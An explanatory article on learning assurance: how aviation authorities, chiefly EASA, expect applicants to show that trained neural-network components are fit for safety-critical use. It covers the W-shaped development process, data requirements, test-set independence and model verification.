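# Learning assurance: what it requires of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

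## What learning assurance is and why aviation needed it

Learning assurance is the evidence that a developer gives a safety authority to justify confidence in a component whose behaviour comes from training on data. The evidence has to support the conclusions that the developer found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the component will perform well enough on inputs it has not processed before. The term comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and aviation equipment in Europe. At the time, EASA had just received the first applications for products that make limited use of machine learning.

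Learning assurance extends development assurance, the method aviation already used to keep errors out of software through written requirements, tracing, review and testing. Much of development assurance relies on somebody having decided what each line of a program should do, which nobody does for the numbers inside a neural network. Under both methods, the organisation seeking approval, which regulators call the applicant, has to supply the evidence.

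### How authorities approve conventional software

An aircraft safety assessment begins with the consequences of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions on large aeroplanes into five classes and gives an allowable probability for each. The class normally determines the assurance level, from A to E, that developers work to.

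| Failure class | Typical effect on people | Allowable average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
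| Minor | Discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The probability is an average over a whole fleet. Engineers estimate how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A rate of 10⁻⁹ means once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures combine instead of demonstrating it by flying. If each of two independent computers fails about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights. The FAA also rules out any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

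This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break. But a programming mistake is in every copy of the software from the first day and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Under the FAA's definitions, an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. For software, authorities therefore look at how the developer worked. The FAA defines development assurance as the "planned and systematic actions" that show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that the developer has identified and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

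How much work that takes depends on the assurance level. As Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL, engineers set the level according to how severe a failure would be and what protections exist elsewhere in the system. Developers then follow the software standard DO-178C, or ED-12C in Europe. They write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, write code to meet those, and keep a record linking each piece of code to its requirement and each requirement to its tests.

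Requirements-based tests check only the behavior described in the requirements, but a program may do other things too. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how developers deal with this under DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard. As the tests run, a tool measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code they exercise. At levels A to C, the tests must execute every statement at least once. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

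Suppose a warning should sound when condition A or condition B holds. Two tests, one with only A true and one with both false, produce both outcomes, but a program that ignored B would pass them. MC/DC also requires a test with only B true, which catches the mistake. For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is a minimum of 11 tests instead of 1,024.

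Engineers measure coverage after the requirements-based tests, to check them. If every test passes but one branch of the program never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the branch may do something nobody wanted. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the industry's reasoning that if the tests show that all intended functions work, and coverage shows that the tests reached all the code, there is "a greater level of confidence" that no unintended functions remain. This inference is reasonably sound because, in a conventional program, different behaviours mostly come from different pieces of code.

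### Where the method breaks for a trained component

Supervised learning, the technique on which regulators and researchers have concentrated so far, builds a function from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input xᵢ, say a photograph taken on approach to an airport, with a label yᵢ, say the positions of the runway's corners in that photograph. The developer chooses a general form for the function, written f_θ, where θ stands for all of its adjustable numbers. In a neural network the function is a stack of layers, each containing many simple units called nodes. A node takes the outputs x₁ to x_k of the previous layer and computes something like

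h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_kx_k + b).

The numbers w are weights and b is a bias. Between two fully connected layers of 300 nodes there are 90,000 weights.

Training is a search for values of θ that make the function's answers agree with the labels. A loss function ℓ scores the disagreement on one example, and the training algorithm tries to make the average over all n examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

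The usual algorithm, gradient descent, starts from more or less random weights, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower L, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developer chooses the examples, the labels, the loss function, the number of layers and when to stop, but the algorithm sets the final weights.

It is good practice to keep training, validation and test data separate. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), distinguishes the three by their use. The algorithm builds the model from the training data, developers tune it with the validation data, and they hold back the test data to evaluate the finished model. The weights then stay fixed. According to EASA, a model that kept learning in flight would be incompatible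 with present certification processes.

Tracing is the first practice to fail with machine learning. A reviewer can usually trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves, but can't do this for a weight of 0.0173. The weight's value depends on every example in the training set and on all the other weights, and a second training run from a different starting point would probably produce another value in a model that performs about as well. Reviewers can therefore trace requirements only as far as the data and the training procedure.

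One response is to treat the data as the detailed specification, since the model learns from them what to do. Delseny and colleagues take this view and illustrate its appeal with pedestrian detection. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but nobody can define a person in pixels. A large set of labelled pictures captures the intended meaning better than any sentence does. But the pictures also contain regularities that nobody intended, and the model can learn to act on them. A specification made of data may therefore add functions as well as describe the intended ones, and the developer has no list of the additions.

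Structural coverage should expose such additions, but it almost entirely fails to do so for a neural network. The code is a loop that multiplies, adds and applies the same simple function at every node. Delseny and colleagues point out that nearly every input executes all of it. A handful of images will produce both outcomes of the max(0, ·) operation and satisfy even MC/DC. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would make the component useless but leave the coverage report much the same. Covering each weight separately does not help either, because the network's behaviour depends on the weights' combined effect.

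Researchers have looked for substitutes for line coverage. DeepXplore, a testing method that Delseny and colleagues describe, measures how many nodes a set of test images activates to a significant degree. Node activation varies from image to image, so this measure is more informative. But an active node does not correspond to any requirement, and the DEEL group listed choosing a suitable coverage measure among its open problems.

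That leaves testing on held-back data, which in practice often provides most of the support for an assurance argument. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that such testing is not enough on its own, because a test score does not readily distinguish a model that learned a general mechanism from one that exploits a coincidence in the data. In a well-known example given by EASA, a network learned to tell wolves from dogs fairly accurately by relying on the snow behind the wolves. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, they have the same snow, so the test score does not readily reveal the problem.

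Much of the older method still applies. Developers can test that the multiplication is correct, that numbers do not overflow and that the software meets its deadlines, and the existing standards cover that work. But they cannot conclude from correct arithmetic that the software will behave correctly.

### Origin of the term

The 2020 roadmap called for a "brand new 'design assurance' paradigm" and suggested it might include checks on the correctness and completeness of data, control of bias, measurement of accuracy, and new verification methods. The first detailed process came the same year from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing camera-based landing guidance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and verification going up the right. The study turned this into a W, with separate stages for managing data, training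 the model and verifying both. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) shows the W again.

Two documents from 2021 set out the problem in more detail. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a statement of concerns from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, examined existing software, hardware and system standards to find where and why they could not be relied on for machine learning. The same committee went on to draft a dedicated standard, ED-324. The DEEL white paper, whose contributors came from aviation, rail and car companies, grouped the difficulties under seven headings, including whether anyone can specify the function at all and whether the data are representative. EASA published its first usable guidance in December 2021, centred on the W-shaped process, and acknowledged that several of its objectives needed more research before applicants could practicably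 meet them.

In 2020, EASA held that existing methods could not address the learned parts of a design. It softened its language a little in the second issue of its guidance, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which presents learning assurance as an extension of development assurance for parts of a design where the older methods need "significant adaptations or changes".

### The definition and its two readings

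The definition in that second issue closely follows the FAA's definition of development assurance, and the differences show what EASA thought was missing. Both define assurance as "planned and systematic actions" that substantiate something "at an adequate level of confidence". Planning matters because a good test score obtained afterwards, on whatever data was available, is weak evidence. The applicant has to decide beforehand what data to collect, what performance would be acceptable and how to check it.

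The FAA refers to errors in requirements, design and implementation, whereas EASA refers to errors "in a data-driven learning process". This shifts the focus to activities that the older standards barely mention, such as collecting and labelling data or choosing a loss function. Correcting these errors should enable the "AI/ML constituent" to meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The constituent consists of the model and the ordinary processing before and after it, so the claim also covers faults in steps such as resizing the camera image. The specified level of performance is normally a rate. For example, a learned component might have to place runway corners within two pixels in a stated proportion of images, whereas conventional software either meets a requirement such as closing a valve above a given pressure or does not.

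The last clause, on "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities", has no counterpart in the older definition. Generalisation means performing well on operational inputs outside the development data, and robustness means behaving acceptably in adverse or unusual conditions. With a conventional program, the developer can argue from the code that it will treat an untested input the same way as a similar tested one. A machine-learning component has no readable logic to support that argument, so the developer has to demonstrate its behaviour on untested inputs separately.

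The definition refers to errors in a process, which are different from wrong outputs. It does not mean that the applicant has identified and corrected all behaviours of the component that could cause errors. It is reasonable to want that stronger assurance, since passengers depend on what the component does rather than on how carefully somebody built it, and EASA names the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges its guidance addresses.

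Delseny and colleagues distinguish faults in the learning process from wrong outputs. A fault is something a person did or chose that could affect safety. Their example is setting all the weights to zero before training. Other examples would be mislabelled images and test images that got into the training set. But a well-built component can still give wrong outputs. The chosen form of function may be unable to match the true relation exactly, the training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the algorithm may stop at weights that are good but not the best available. These limitations are inherent in the technique. If the requirement is a correct answer in 99 per cent of cases, a model that errs in the remaining 1 per cent meets it.

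So even a flawless process leaves some wrong outputs, and the rest of the system has to handle them. Delseny and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty with the system's acceptable risk. If the uncertainty is much larger, better engineering of the model will not reduce it enough, and the designer needs an independent safeguard to filter the model's outputs. If the two are similar, the developer has to account for both the model's statistical errors and ordinary engineering faults. The developer can consider only engineering faults, as under existing standards, only if the uncertainty is far below the acceptable risk.

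The stronger reading is also hard to satisfy because there are too many possible inputs to test. The landing model that Valentin and colleagues studied takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour channels of 256 values each, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would produce, but no one can specify exactly which images a camera could produce. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a region. It establishes the absence of error only for that property and region, so the model could still behave harmfully in a way that nobody thought to state as a property.

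"Adequate confidence" is therefore weaker than proof that errors are absent, but it was already the standard in development assurance. Valentin and colleagues note that DO-178C itself accepts that testing cannot show the absence of errors. The difference is that a neural network offers less evidence to support that confidence. For level A software, adequate confidence rests on traced requirements, readable code and MC/DC together; for a network, all three are missing or provide almost no evidence. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of new evidence an applicant needs but leave open how much is enough for a given criticality. EASA took a cautious approach, stating that at first it would accept no supervised-learning constituent containing items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which works from unlabelled data, it would accept only level D.

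A middle position between the two readings is "innocuity", which Delseny and colleagues list among the properties that the FAA has proposed as a general basis for certification. It requires that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour have no unacceptable effect on safety. An applicant may therefore leave unintended behaviour in the component if its effect on safety is acceptable. This seems closer to what a safety authority needs, but it is still demanding because the applicant has to bound the consequences of behaviours that may not have been listed.

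### The argument as a chain of claims

An applicant essentially has to show five things: that the applicant has described the conditions of use, that the data cover those conditions, that the model learned the intended relation from the data, that what it learned carries over to new inputs, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one that passed the tests. Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for a gap in another, and some of the evidence for the later claims depends on the earlier ones being true.

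For a component that finds a runway in camera images, the operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions of use as stated ranges for things like distance, approach angle, daylight and visibility. Domain experts can review the list, and engineers can check it against the system's requirements. The ODD is inadequate if it omits a condition that matters, such as glare from standing water. All later work may then address the wrong domain, even if it is done well.

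To cover the operational design domain (ODD), data must be complete and representative. They are complete if they reach the whole ODD, and representative if conditions occur in them in about the same proportions as in operation. Completeness quickly becomes hard to achieve as parameters are added. Ten parameters divided into five ranges each give almost ten million combinations, and a single missing combination may be the one that matters. Representativeness is difficult for a more basic reason. Delseny and colleagues observe that nobody can show that a sample represents the true distribution of conditions without knowing that distribution. Simulators can easily fill in missing combinations, but the simulated images may not resemble real ones closely enough.

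A model can do well on good data by relying on a misleading cue instead of the intended relation, as the wolf classifier did. Valentin and colleagues made one of the few direct attempts to show that a model had learned the intended relation. They trained a runway model on images from two simulators and two satellite sources, then broke its internal activity down into 512 recurring elements. They classed elements that behaved alike across all four sources as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style, such as haze or colour grading. The model's output depended almost entirely on the content elements. This is useful evidence that the model does not depend on the look of one source, but it is less useful for ruling out a misleading cue that all four sources share, because the method would class that cue as content.

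Generalisation is the claim that performance in development predicts performance in operation. Developers support it with results on held-back test data, sometimes together with a statistical bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error in development and in service. This evidence does not support the claim if the test data were not independent. Independence can be lost without anyone cheating, for example if frames from the same approach end up in both the training and test sets, or if a team tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best test score. The evidence also fails if operating conditions differ from those in the data, and testing won't reveal the difference because the test set has the same gaps as the training set.

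The last claim concerns the move from the trained model to the inference model, the version converted to run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers typically train the model on large machines with high numerical precision. An aircraft computer has less memory and power, so they may store the weights in fewer bits. The problems Delseny and colleagues list include weights represented incorrectly on the target computer, too little memory and a loss of accuracy from coarser arithmetic. Small changes can be serious. In a typical runway approach, errors above two pixels in the image may put the aircraft's estimated position out by hundreds of metres, according to Valentin and colleagues. The applicant can compare the two versions on the same inputs and repeat the tests on the target computer. The DEEL group notes that coarser arithmetic sometimes improves a network's generalisation, but even then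 the installed model differs slightly from the one whose test results the applicant submitted.

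## What the European regulator's guidance requires, step by step

The fullest published statement of what learning assurance requires is Issue 02 of EASA's (2024) concept paper on machine learning, released that March. It is guidance with no legal force of its own, and following it does not guarantee approval, but EASA can make it part of the approval of a particular product. When EASA published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, the extra requirements an authority writes when existing rules do not cover a new feature. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposed Issue 03, which covers further techniques and more autonomous systems. But *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's planned rules on AI, names Issue 02 as the basis of the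 work.

The guidance consists of numbered objectives, which state what the applicant should show, and "anticipated" means of compliance, which are the methods EASA has in mind so far for showing it. In 2024, the means of compliance for several of the hardest objectives were incomplete, and EASA was waiting for research results. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use. Applicants therefore have considerable freedom to choose their methods, but they have to persuade the authority that those methods work.

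### The W-shaped process

A learned component is developed in two stages. A team trains a model, and engineers then turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft. EASA therefore joins two of the V-shaped processes used for conventional development into a W. In the left-hand V, the team writes requirements, prepares data, trains the model and verifies it. In the right-hand V, engineers implement the model on the aircraft computer and verify it again. The applicant then reviews whether all this checking was adequate and confirms that the component meets its requirements.

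The top of the W uses the usual methods to pass requirements down from the aircraft to the component, while the ordinary parts of the system go through their own V. The lower part of the W involves much more repetition than the drawing suggests, because the team may have to collect more data or change the training settings after a poor test result.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

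Under the first objective, DA-01, the applicant writes a plan that proposes how to meet each later objective. This makes it harder to choose the criteria after seeing the results. It also lets the authority object to a method before the applicant has spent years on it.

The applicant then records the component's requirements (DA-02). These include the usual ones for function, safety, security and interfaces, and some that conventional software rarely needs, such as detecting inputs unlike the development data. A missing requirement is hard to catch later, because the tests check the component against the recorded ones.

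DA-03 concerns the operational design domain (ODD). EASA separates the operational domain (OD), which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the more detailed ODD of the learned component. Werner and colleagues warn that the car industry uses "ODD" for what EASA calls the OD. For a landing camera, the OD might specify rain and daylight, while the ODD adds image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD can be narrower than the OD if, for example, the model performs badly in heavy rain. Occasionally one of the ODD's ranges is wider than the OD's, because data from just outside the required range can improve performance inside it.

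The applicant must also record how the ranges depend on each other. For example, an aircraft on a three-degree approach is about 160 metres up at three kilometres from touchdown. A height of ten metres and a distance of three kilometres may each be within range, but they don't occur together in a normal approach. If the ODD listed only separate ranges, the team would waste effort collecting data for impossible combinations and might miss some of the possible ones.

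The ODD serves many of the purposes that detailed requirements serve for conventional software. According to Werner and colleagues, developers use it to set requirements for the data, check whether the data are complete, estimate how well the model generalises and decide how the component should behave on unfamiliar inputs. If a parameter is missing from the ODD, none of these activities is likely to reveal the omission. EASA's main safeguard is a review by experts in both the aircraft system and the learned component (DA-07), which works only if one of them thinks of the missing parameter.

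Werner and colleagues tried to make defining the operational design domain (ODD) more systematic by using a fixed sequence of steps and a table format for the parameters. They applied this method to a collision-avoidance network and produced a more detailed ODD than others had for the same use. The added detail is some evidence for their method, although the ODD could still be incomplete. The difference also suggests that competent teams can describe the same conditions quite differently, so data that are complete under one description may have gaps under another.

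EASA also lets the team refine the ODD during development and stop once the model reaches the required performance, so a team could remove every condition in which the model does badly. This is acceptable if the aircraft's operating limits exclude those conditions or another part of the system handles them, but it makes the test results misleading if the component will still have to work in them.

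The applicant also writes data quality requirements (DA-04). These set the necessary accuracy, resolution, completeness, representativeness and independence of the data, the rules for labelling it, and the means of tracing each item to its origin and protecting it from corruption. DA-05 covers how data is processed in development and in flight. For example, developers might train a model on altitudes from 0 to 5,000 feet, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that 2,500 feet becomes 0.5. If the aircraft's software rescales from 0 to 10,000 feet instead, 2,500 feet becomes 0.25, which a correctly trained model would interpret as 1,250 feet, making the component dangerously wrong.

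Some requirements arise only as the work proceeds. A team might shrink its images to speed up training, which leaves a distant runway only a few pixels wide. No aircraft requirement called for that choice, so the safety engineers may not know about it. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant passes these "derived" requirements to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, and documents their effects. By the end of this stage, the applicant has the plan, the requirements, the ODD, a preliminary architecture (DA-06) and records of the reviews.

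### Preparing and separating the data

Under DM-01, the team collects data that fit the ODD and the quality requirements. It can fill gaps by altering existing examples (rotating or cropping images, for instance) or by generating synthetic ones. DM-02 covers labelling, where errors are particularly harmful because the model learns from them and the tests may treat them as correct answers. If the same people mislabel the far end of a displaced runway threshold throughout the collection, a model that reproduces their mistake will score well. The team therefore needs to check the labels against something other than the model's results.

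Cleaning the data (DM-03 and DM-04) can introduce errors as well as remove them. EASA mentions deleting records with missing values or filling the gaps with a typical value, usually the mean. The mean may be harmless for a slowly changing temperature, but it would be badly wrong for an aircraft's position halfway through a turn. Engineers may also mistake a rare but real event for a sensor fault and delete the measurement, which removes one of the most important cases for the model. EASA expects the team to confirm that the data still meet the quality requirements after each transformation.

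For some models, engineers also choose or construct the most informative inputs, called features (DM-05). For example, they might calculate speed from successive positions so that the model doesn't have to learn to. This step is often unnecessary for images, because the networks usually used for them learn features during training.

DM-06 then requires three separate data sets, for training, validation and testing. The word "validation" is confusing here because in aviation, validating a requirement means checking that it is the right one, whereas machine-learning engineers use validation data to compare and tune models. They don't use the test set for either purpose, so its results can support a claim about how the model will perform on new inputs.

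For safety-related applications, EASA expects the team to allocate the test set independently, with no data points shared with the training and validation sets. This rule is easy to check, but it still allows near-identical frames from the same landing approach to appear in different sets, and the test would then mostly measure memorization. It is safer to assign all the frames from a flight, or better still from an airport, to a single set.

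For low-criticality applications, EASA suggests that a certain proportion of shared data might be acceptable. A small proportion of exact duplicates lowers the measured error only slightly. If a model is wrong on 2 per cent of new images and one test image in ten is a copy that it has memorised, the measured error is 1.8 per cent. Near-duplicates could be much worse because they can affect the whole test set while the count of shared data points stays at zero.

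Under objective DM-07, the applicant checks the data against all the quality requirements, including completeness and representativeness. EASA was still looking to outside research for better methods for both. The applicant should also be able to trace each data set back to its sources and reproduce every operation on it. Objective CM-01 extends version control and archiving to the data and the tools that transformed them. Without these records, an investigator who found a systematic labelling error after an accident could not tell which models had been trained on the mislabelled data.

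EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data where appropriate, such as at the limits of the flight envelope. The exception is a surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slower, more accurate calculation. Its test data can come entirely from the original calculation. The applicant then has to establish how accurate that calculation is (SU-01), because the surrogate can reproduce its errors, and deal with the extra uncertainty from approximating it (SU-02).

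### Choosing and training the model

Before training, the applicant describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and sets requirements for the training process (LM-02). These include the learning algorithm, the starting values of the weights, the acceptable levels of stability and robustness, and the link between the loss function and the performance the system needs.

That last link is easy to get wrong. Suppose a landing system can tolerate errors of up to two pixels in the position of a runway corner. Model A is off by half a pixel in 99 images and by 50 pixels in the hundredth. Model B is off by 1.2 pixels in every image. Model A scores better on a loss function that averages the error, because its average is just under one pixel, but only model B stays within the limit. More data or more careful coding won't correct this, because the training algorithm is minimizing the loss the developer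 specified.

LM-03 concerns the hardware and software used for training. An applicant who wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it separately has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. LM-04 requires the applicant to provide a numerical bound on the generalisation gap, and LM-14 requires a check of that bound against the test data after training. EASA acknowledges that the classical bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the team has an unreasonable amount of training data.

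The team then trains the model and records the results, including training loss curves and performance on validation data (LM-05). If the error keeps falling on the training data but begins to rise on the validation data, the model is probably memorising examples. If the team later removes some weights or stores them less precisely, it has to document the effect (LM-06).

LM-07 covers the choice between simple and complex models. A model that is too simple has high bias, meaning it misses part of the true relation and makes the same kind of mistake however much data it gets. An overly complex model can have high variance, meaning it fits chance patterns in its training sample and would come out noticeably different if trained on another sample. Engineers can estimate bias and variance by training repeatedly on different portions of the data. EASA allows the applicant to prefer a simpler model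 with slightly more bias if it still meets the performance requirements, since it may generalise better and is easier to explain.

The applicant also has to show that the training process is reproducible. If only one training run in ten produces an acceptable model and the developer submits that one, a good test score might be partly luck, and the developer could not count on a comparable result when correcting a fault or adding an airport.

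### Verifying the trained model

Most of the direct evidence about the model's behaviour comes from LM-08 to LM-15. The team first confirms that bias and variance are within the limits set earlier (LM-08). EASA suggests calculating them here from errors on the training data, which is a weak check by itself because a model that has memorised every example has no such errors. Performance on the test set (LM-09) is more important. The applicant passes the measured performance to the safety assessment, where engineers judge whether the whole system can tolerate the model's error rate.

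A model can score well overall and still fail one of its requirements. If very short runways are rare in the test set, for example, a landing model could be right on 99 per cent of the images and wrong on nearly all the images that show such runways. Under LM-10, the team therefore tests the model against each requirement and confirms that the test cases cover all of them.

Two of the objectives concern stability. For LM-11, engineers disturb the training process by replacing some examples, adding labelling errors or changing the random starting weights, and see how much the resulting model changes. For LM-12, they disturb the trained model's inputs, for instance with the amount of sensor noise expected in service. They have to do this across the whole ODD, including its rare and extreme cases. A model can pass one analysis and fail the other, since training might reliably produce similar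 models whose answers all change greatly when the image becomes slightly grainy.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. It also requires tests to include inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial cases, which are inputs chosen to make the model fail, whether or not a requirement mentions them. Ordinary tests sample typical conditions and may miss a small region of inputs where the model fails badly. An optimisation program can search for such a region. EASA considers formal methods promising for this purpose but notes that they so far appear limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof that small changes to one image do not alter the model's answer is useful but does not apply to other images.

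Engineers can add the adversarial inputs they find to the training data and retrain the model. The retrained model will probably pass those cases, so the team needs to search for new adversarial inputs to find out whether it has become more robust in general. When verification is complete, the team records a full description of the final model (LM-15), which becomes the reference for implementation.

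### Why repeated testing can invalidate a test set

EASA warns that the team may need a new independent test set if it changes the data or the training settings after seeing the test results. Aviation data is expensive to collect, but reusing the old test set can overstate the model's performance, because the team has already used those results to guide its changes.

Suppose a team trains twenty models, each of which would be wrong on 2 per cent of images in service, and tests them on the same 1,000 images. A model will make 20 errors on average, but chance will typically move the count by four or five either way. If the models' mistakes are independent, the best of the twenty will probably make about 12. The team selects that model and reports an error rate of 1.2 per cent, although it is no better than the others. Real models would share many mistakes, so the distortion would usually be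 smaller, but the selected model would still look better than it is.

Collecting training data in response to test failures can make a test score misleading, as selection can. If a model fails on all five test images of wet runways, the team may sensibly collect hundreds more for training. The new model then passes the five images and may really be better on wet runways. But the team has corrected only a weakness that the test set happened to contain, so the improved score overstates the improvement on new inputs as a whole.

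Reusing the test set is sometimes acceptable. EASA expects engineers to run the same test data through both the trained model and the version on the aircraft computer, because different inputs would make the comparison harder to interpret. This reuse does no harm as long as nobody uses the results to choose or adjust the model. Ideally, an applicant would log each use of the test set and what the team changed afterwards. The existing objectives on documentation and version control could support such a log.

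### Moving the model to the aircraft computer

Implementation can change a model that has passed all its tests. Under IMP-01 to IMP-03, the applicant sets requirements for memory, processing time and the permitted difference between the outputs of the trained and inference models. The applicant also passes any derived requirements to the safety assessment. Engineers then convert the model to a suitable format, remove the parts needed only for training and adapt the calculations to the aircraft's processor. They record the effect of each transformation (IMP-04).

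EASA allows optimisations at this stage only if they leave the model's behaviour and performance unchanged within the agreed tolerances. If removing weights would change the model's outputs, engineers have to return to the learning stage and verify the altered model there. This prevents a change in learned behaviour from being treated as a programming detail and escaping verification.

Existing aviation standards cover most of the software and hardware development (IMP-05), but EASA says that graphics processors and other AI accelerators will need separate guidance, partly because their timing can be hard to predict. The applicant then verifies that the transformations preserved the model's properties (IMP-06), assesses any differences between the training and aircraft platforms (IMP-07), and repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness (IMP-08 to IMP-10). Finally, engineers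 test the component on its target computer and in its subsystem, connected to representative sensors (IMP-11). This can reveal faults that tests on stored images would miss, such as a camera that delivers frames late.

### Checking the checks and looking for unintended behaviour

At the end of the W, the applicant reviews the verification itself. DM-08 covers the ODD and the data, LM-16 the tests of the trained model, and IMP-12 the tests of the component. EASA gives this "verification of verification" a role similar to structural coverage in conventional software, where it helps support confidence that there is no unintended behaviour.

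One measure is whether the performance evaluation covered every combination of ranges for each pair of ODD parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations. That makes 1,125 combinations to cover, far fewer than the nearly ten million combinations of all ten parameters. A single image covers 45 of the 1,125.

Pairwise coverage is reasonable for finding problems that involve one or two conditions, such as low sun and a wet runway. It could easily miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the approach is unusually steep. It also reveals nothing about features outside the ODD, such as a pattern of buildings near the airports in the training data. ODD coverage is a weaker substitute for structural coverage because it is based on the developer's description of the conditions, while structural coverage is based on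 the program itself and can reveal code that isn't in the requirements.

EASA partly recognises this, and expects its separate explainability objectives to help. Under EXP-01 to EXP-03, the applicant identifies who needs explanations of the model, such as engineers and accident investigators, establishes what they need to know and chooses how to explain it. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. For the network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, it could show that the animals had little influence. But a few sensible-looking maps do not show that a model uses no bad cues.

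Further objectives require the system to check in service whether inputs stay within the ODD and whether outputs and their confidence stay within set limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07), and to record the results (EXP-08). The input check covers the distribution of the data as well as its range. Each foggy image might be acceptable by itself, but if half the landings take place in fog when the developers assumed one in twenty, the average performance measured in development no longer applies.

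### Reused and pre-trained models

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained. EASA permits this but requires the applicant to assess whether the model's purpose, ODD, performance and documentation suit the new use (RU-01). For an off-the-shelf model, the applicant prepares a test set and verifies the model's behaviour, but relies on the supplier's documents for much of the evidence about training. If the documents are inadequate, the applicant must meet the training objectives itself, which would be very difficult without the training data.

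An applicant will also find it hard to show that the test data are independent if the supplier trained the model on a large collection of images from the internet. Public photographs of airports, for example, may already be in the training data. Testing on new photographs would remove most of the risk of overlap, but not the risk of a hidden bias in the original data.

Another objective, RU-03, requires the applicant to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. In conventional software this can mean switching off a module, but a neural network may use the same weights for several functions. For example, an engineer can suppress the output that reports cars, but the internal features that detect cars may still influence how the network detects runways.

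In transfer learning, developers keep some of an existing network and train the rest for a new task. They often leave the early layers unchanged because these respond to general features such as edges and colours. EASA applies nearly all the data, learning and implementation objectives to the new model, and also requires an analysis of the original one. The applicant gets much more direct evidence this way than by buying a finished model, but the retained layers still depend on data the applicant may never have seen.

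When an applicant reuses its own approved model, the amount of new work depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | Main work to do again | Main evidence that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | A function approved for one airport moves to another | ODD ranges, data, training and testing, most of implementation | Model architecture and training requirements |
| Task | A detector of aircraft now has to detect drones | Practically everything | Very little |
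| Training tools | The developer adopts a new version of the training software | Learning and implementation | ODD and data |
| Aircraft computer | The same model runs on a new processor | Implementation and parts of the architecture | Data and nearly all learning evidence |

The final reviews under DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 apply in every case. EASA also allows an applicant to raise a component to a higher assurance level and to reconstruct missing evidence by reverse engineering. Reconstruction seems reasonable for a missing architecture description but is harder to justify for a missing data collection plan, because that plan is meant to constrain choices before anyone knows the results.

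### How the requirements scale, and what EASA will not yet accept

The effort depends partly on the assurance level. For each objective, EASA specifies whether an applicant at a given level must meet it, must meet it with independence, or may choose whether to meet it. Independence here means that someone other than the developer must carry out the check. The data requirements can also become stricter as the level rises.

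The objectives also depend, separately, on how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can select and perform actions while a person oversees and can override it. The level mainly affects the objectives on interaction with people. It does not measure danger, because a Level 1 system that only displays information can be safety-critical if a pilot relies on it.

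EASA has initially barred level A and B items in supervised learning instead of asking for more evidence. This normally excludes anything whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA cites the shortage of operating experience and the lack of accepted means of compliance for some difficult objectives at those levels.

In conventional systems, designers can sometimes develop an item to a lower assurance level than its function would suggest, because an independent item protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this for any item inside a learned component, including the conventional software that prepares its inputs. The rule is cautious, since it applies even to a simple, well-understood filter, but it stops applicants from using the system's architecture to get round the limit before anyone has much experience with these components.

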